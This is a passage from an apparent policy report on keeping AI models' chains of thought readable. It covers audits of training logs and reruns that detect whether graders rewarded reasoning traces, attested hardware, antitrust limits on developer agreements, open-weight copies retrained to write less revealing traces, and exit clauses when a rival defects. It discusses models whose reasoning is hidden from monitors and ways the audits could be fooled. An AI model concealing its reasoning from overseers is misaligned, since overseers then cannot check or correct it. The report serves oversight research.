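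Such a log rules out later tampering but not false entries. The cryptography is mature, and other industries have used similar logs for years, but developers lack an agreed format that includes everything each grader received.

Partial reruns, which repeat short stretches of training from saved versions of the model, can expose false log entries. To check for trace grading, the auditor should also rerun the graders on their logged inputs. If a grader reproduces the logged rewards without seeing the trace, the trace probably did not influence them.

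How much of a run an auditor must repeat depends on how rare the violation is. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 50 of them, rerunning about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only 10, the auditor needs to rerun about 260, roughly a quarter of the run. Large training runs are also hard to repeat exactly, because chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and might miss a weak penalty on traces as a result. The method is plausible for small models, but no developer appears to have demonstrated it publicly on a frontier reinforcement learning run.

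Attested hardware would produce evidence during training. Some current AI chips can sign a statement identifying the software they started with, and an auditor can check the signature. If the auditor had already read the reward code and confirmed that it removed traces, the signature would be evidence that the approved code had run. But graders often run on other machines, so the auditor would need signatures from those too. Companies sell this technology mainly to protect customers' data on rented computers, and using it to prove the history of a run across many thousands of chips is still a research problem. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also defeated similar protections, which matters here because the developer controls the machines.

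Even with perfect signatures, a developer could have done some of the training on undeclared chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) says that countries verifying an AI treaty would benefit from knowing where the chips are, how developers use them, and what the resulting models can do. The full report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledges that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible. It argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them given enough political will, and that the same approaches could work for domestic regulation. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that research and policy work now could reduce the cost and security concerns of later agreements.

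For the next few years, the most practical arrangement is probably committed logs and an auditor inside each company. Using the same auditor for all the companies would make the results easier to compare. But if Anthropic and OpenAI bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once, the companies might have to accept separate auditors who follow a common procedure.

### Antitrust law

Competition law could prevent companies from making some of these promises to one another. The United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union has a similar rule, with an exception for agreements that benefit consumers and include only the restrictions needed to produce those benefits. If the leading developers agreed not to use a cheaper architecture, a regulator could treat this as an agreement to keep costs high and limit innovation.

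Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers should have a stronger defence than the carmakers, because they would be restraining a riskier technology rather than a safer one. But the case shows that agreements about technical development can be illegal even if they do not cover prices.

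Companies can design the agreement to lower the risk. A promise to publish test results in a common format restricts competition much less than a promise not to build something. An independent auditor can tell the other members whether each company complied without revealing that company's costs or plans. The phrase "all else equal" in the Frontier Model Forum's norms weakens them as commitments, but it also leaves each member free to make its own decisions.

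A developer could also make a public pledge on its own. If the tax is large enough that developers need a binding restriction, legislation is legally safer than an agreement among competitors, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Procurement rules would have a similar advantage, because each developer could decide separately whether to meet the government's standard.

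### Developers and models outside the agreement

*Transparency Disclosures* discusses coordination only among American developers, but an agreement among the American leaders would leave out companies that may soon match them. If an outsider sells a cheaper model with hidden reasoning, members lose customers and have more to gain from breaking the agreement, while the penalties stay the same. A law that applies to every model sold in a country would reduce this problem there, but it would not stop a foreign developer from using a model with hidden reasoning for its own research.

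Some developers outside the agreement may take care with their reasoning traces. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* mentions, with some hedging, that DeepSeek made significant efforts to make its R1 model's reasoning readable. If those efforts included rewards on the trace, a flat ban on such rewards would have prohibited them, which could make it harder to bring a company like DeepSeek into the agreement.

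Open-weight models are easier to check than closed ones in some respects, because anyone can inspect the architecture, read the raw traces, and test how well the model reasons without writing its reasoning down. Training is less visible, because the weights contain no record of what the graders read. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* therefore relies on the details that developers have made available. The larger difficulty is that, after release, anyone with enough computing power can train a copy to write shorter or less revealing traces, and the original developer can't recall it. An agreement could require a developer to test the version it releases, but responsibility for modified copies would have to rest with whoever modifies or deploys them.

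### If a rival defects

Companies would be reluctant to sign an agreement that left them bound while a competitor ignored it. An exit clause would reassure them, but one that is too easy to trigger could end the agreement over a mistake. If five members each undergo two audits a year, and each audit has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is about 45%. An adverse finding should therefore lead to a second audit, ideally by different people, before any member may leave.

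Existing treaties show how members can respond to a violation without ending the agreement. After Syria used chemical weapons, the other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges under it, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). An agreement among developers could similarly suspend a member's right to describe its models as compliant, and a government could award contracts only to developers that retain that right. The same paper describes accusations that Russia undermined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls and makes decisions by consensus, by blocking updates to its control lists. Definitions of latent reasoning will need frequent revision, so developers would be unwise to give each member a veto.

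A sudden end to the agreement could be worse than never having had an agreement. The Delaney report's co-author worries that companies might keep reasoning readable for a few years while accumulating vast computing power, then apply all of it at once to the newly permitted architectures. This could cause a dangerous jump in capabilities. He is undecided whether this risk outweighs the benefit of a few more years of insight into how models reason, though he leans towards preserving readable traces.

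An exit clause could limit how far members depart from the agreement after a rival breaks a term, by releasing them from only that term after perhaps 90 days' notice. If the rival had doubled the depth of its models, the others could double theirs but would need another vote to go further. To apply this limit, they would need a verified figure for the rival's depth.
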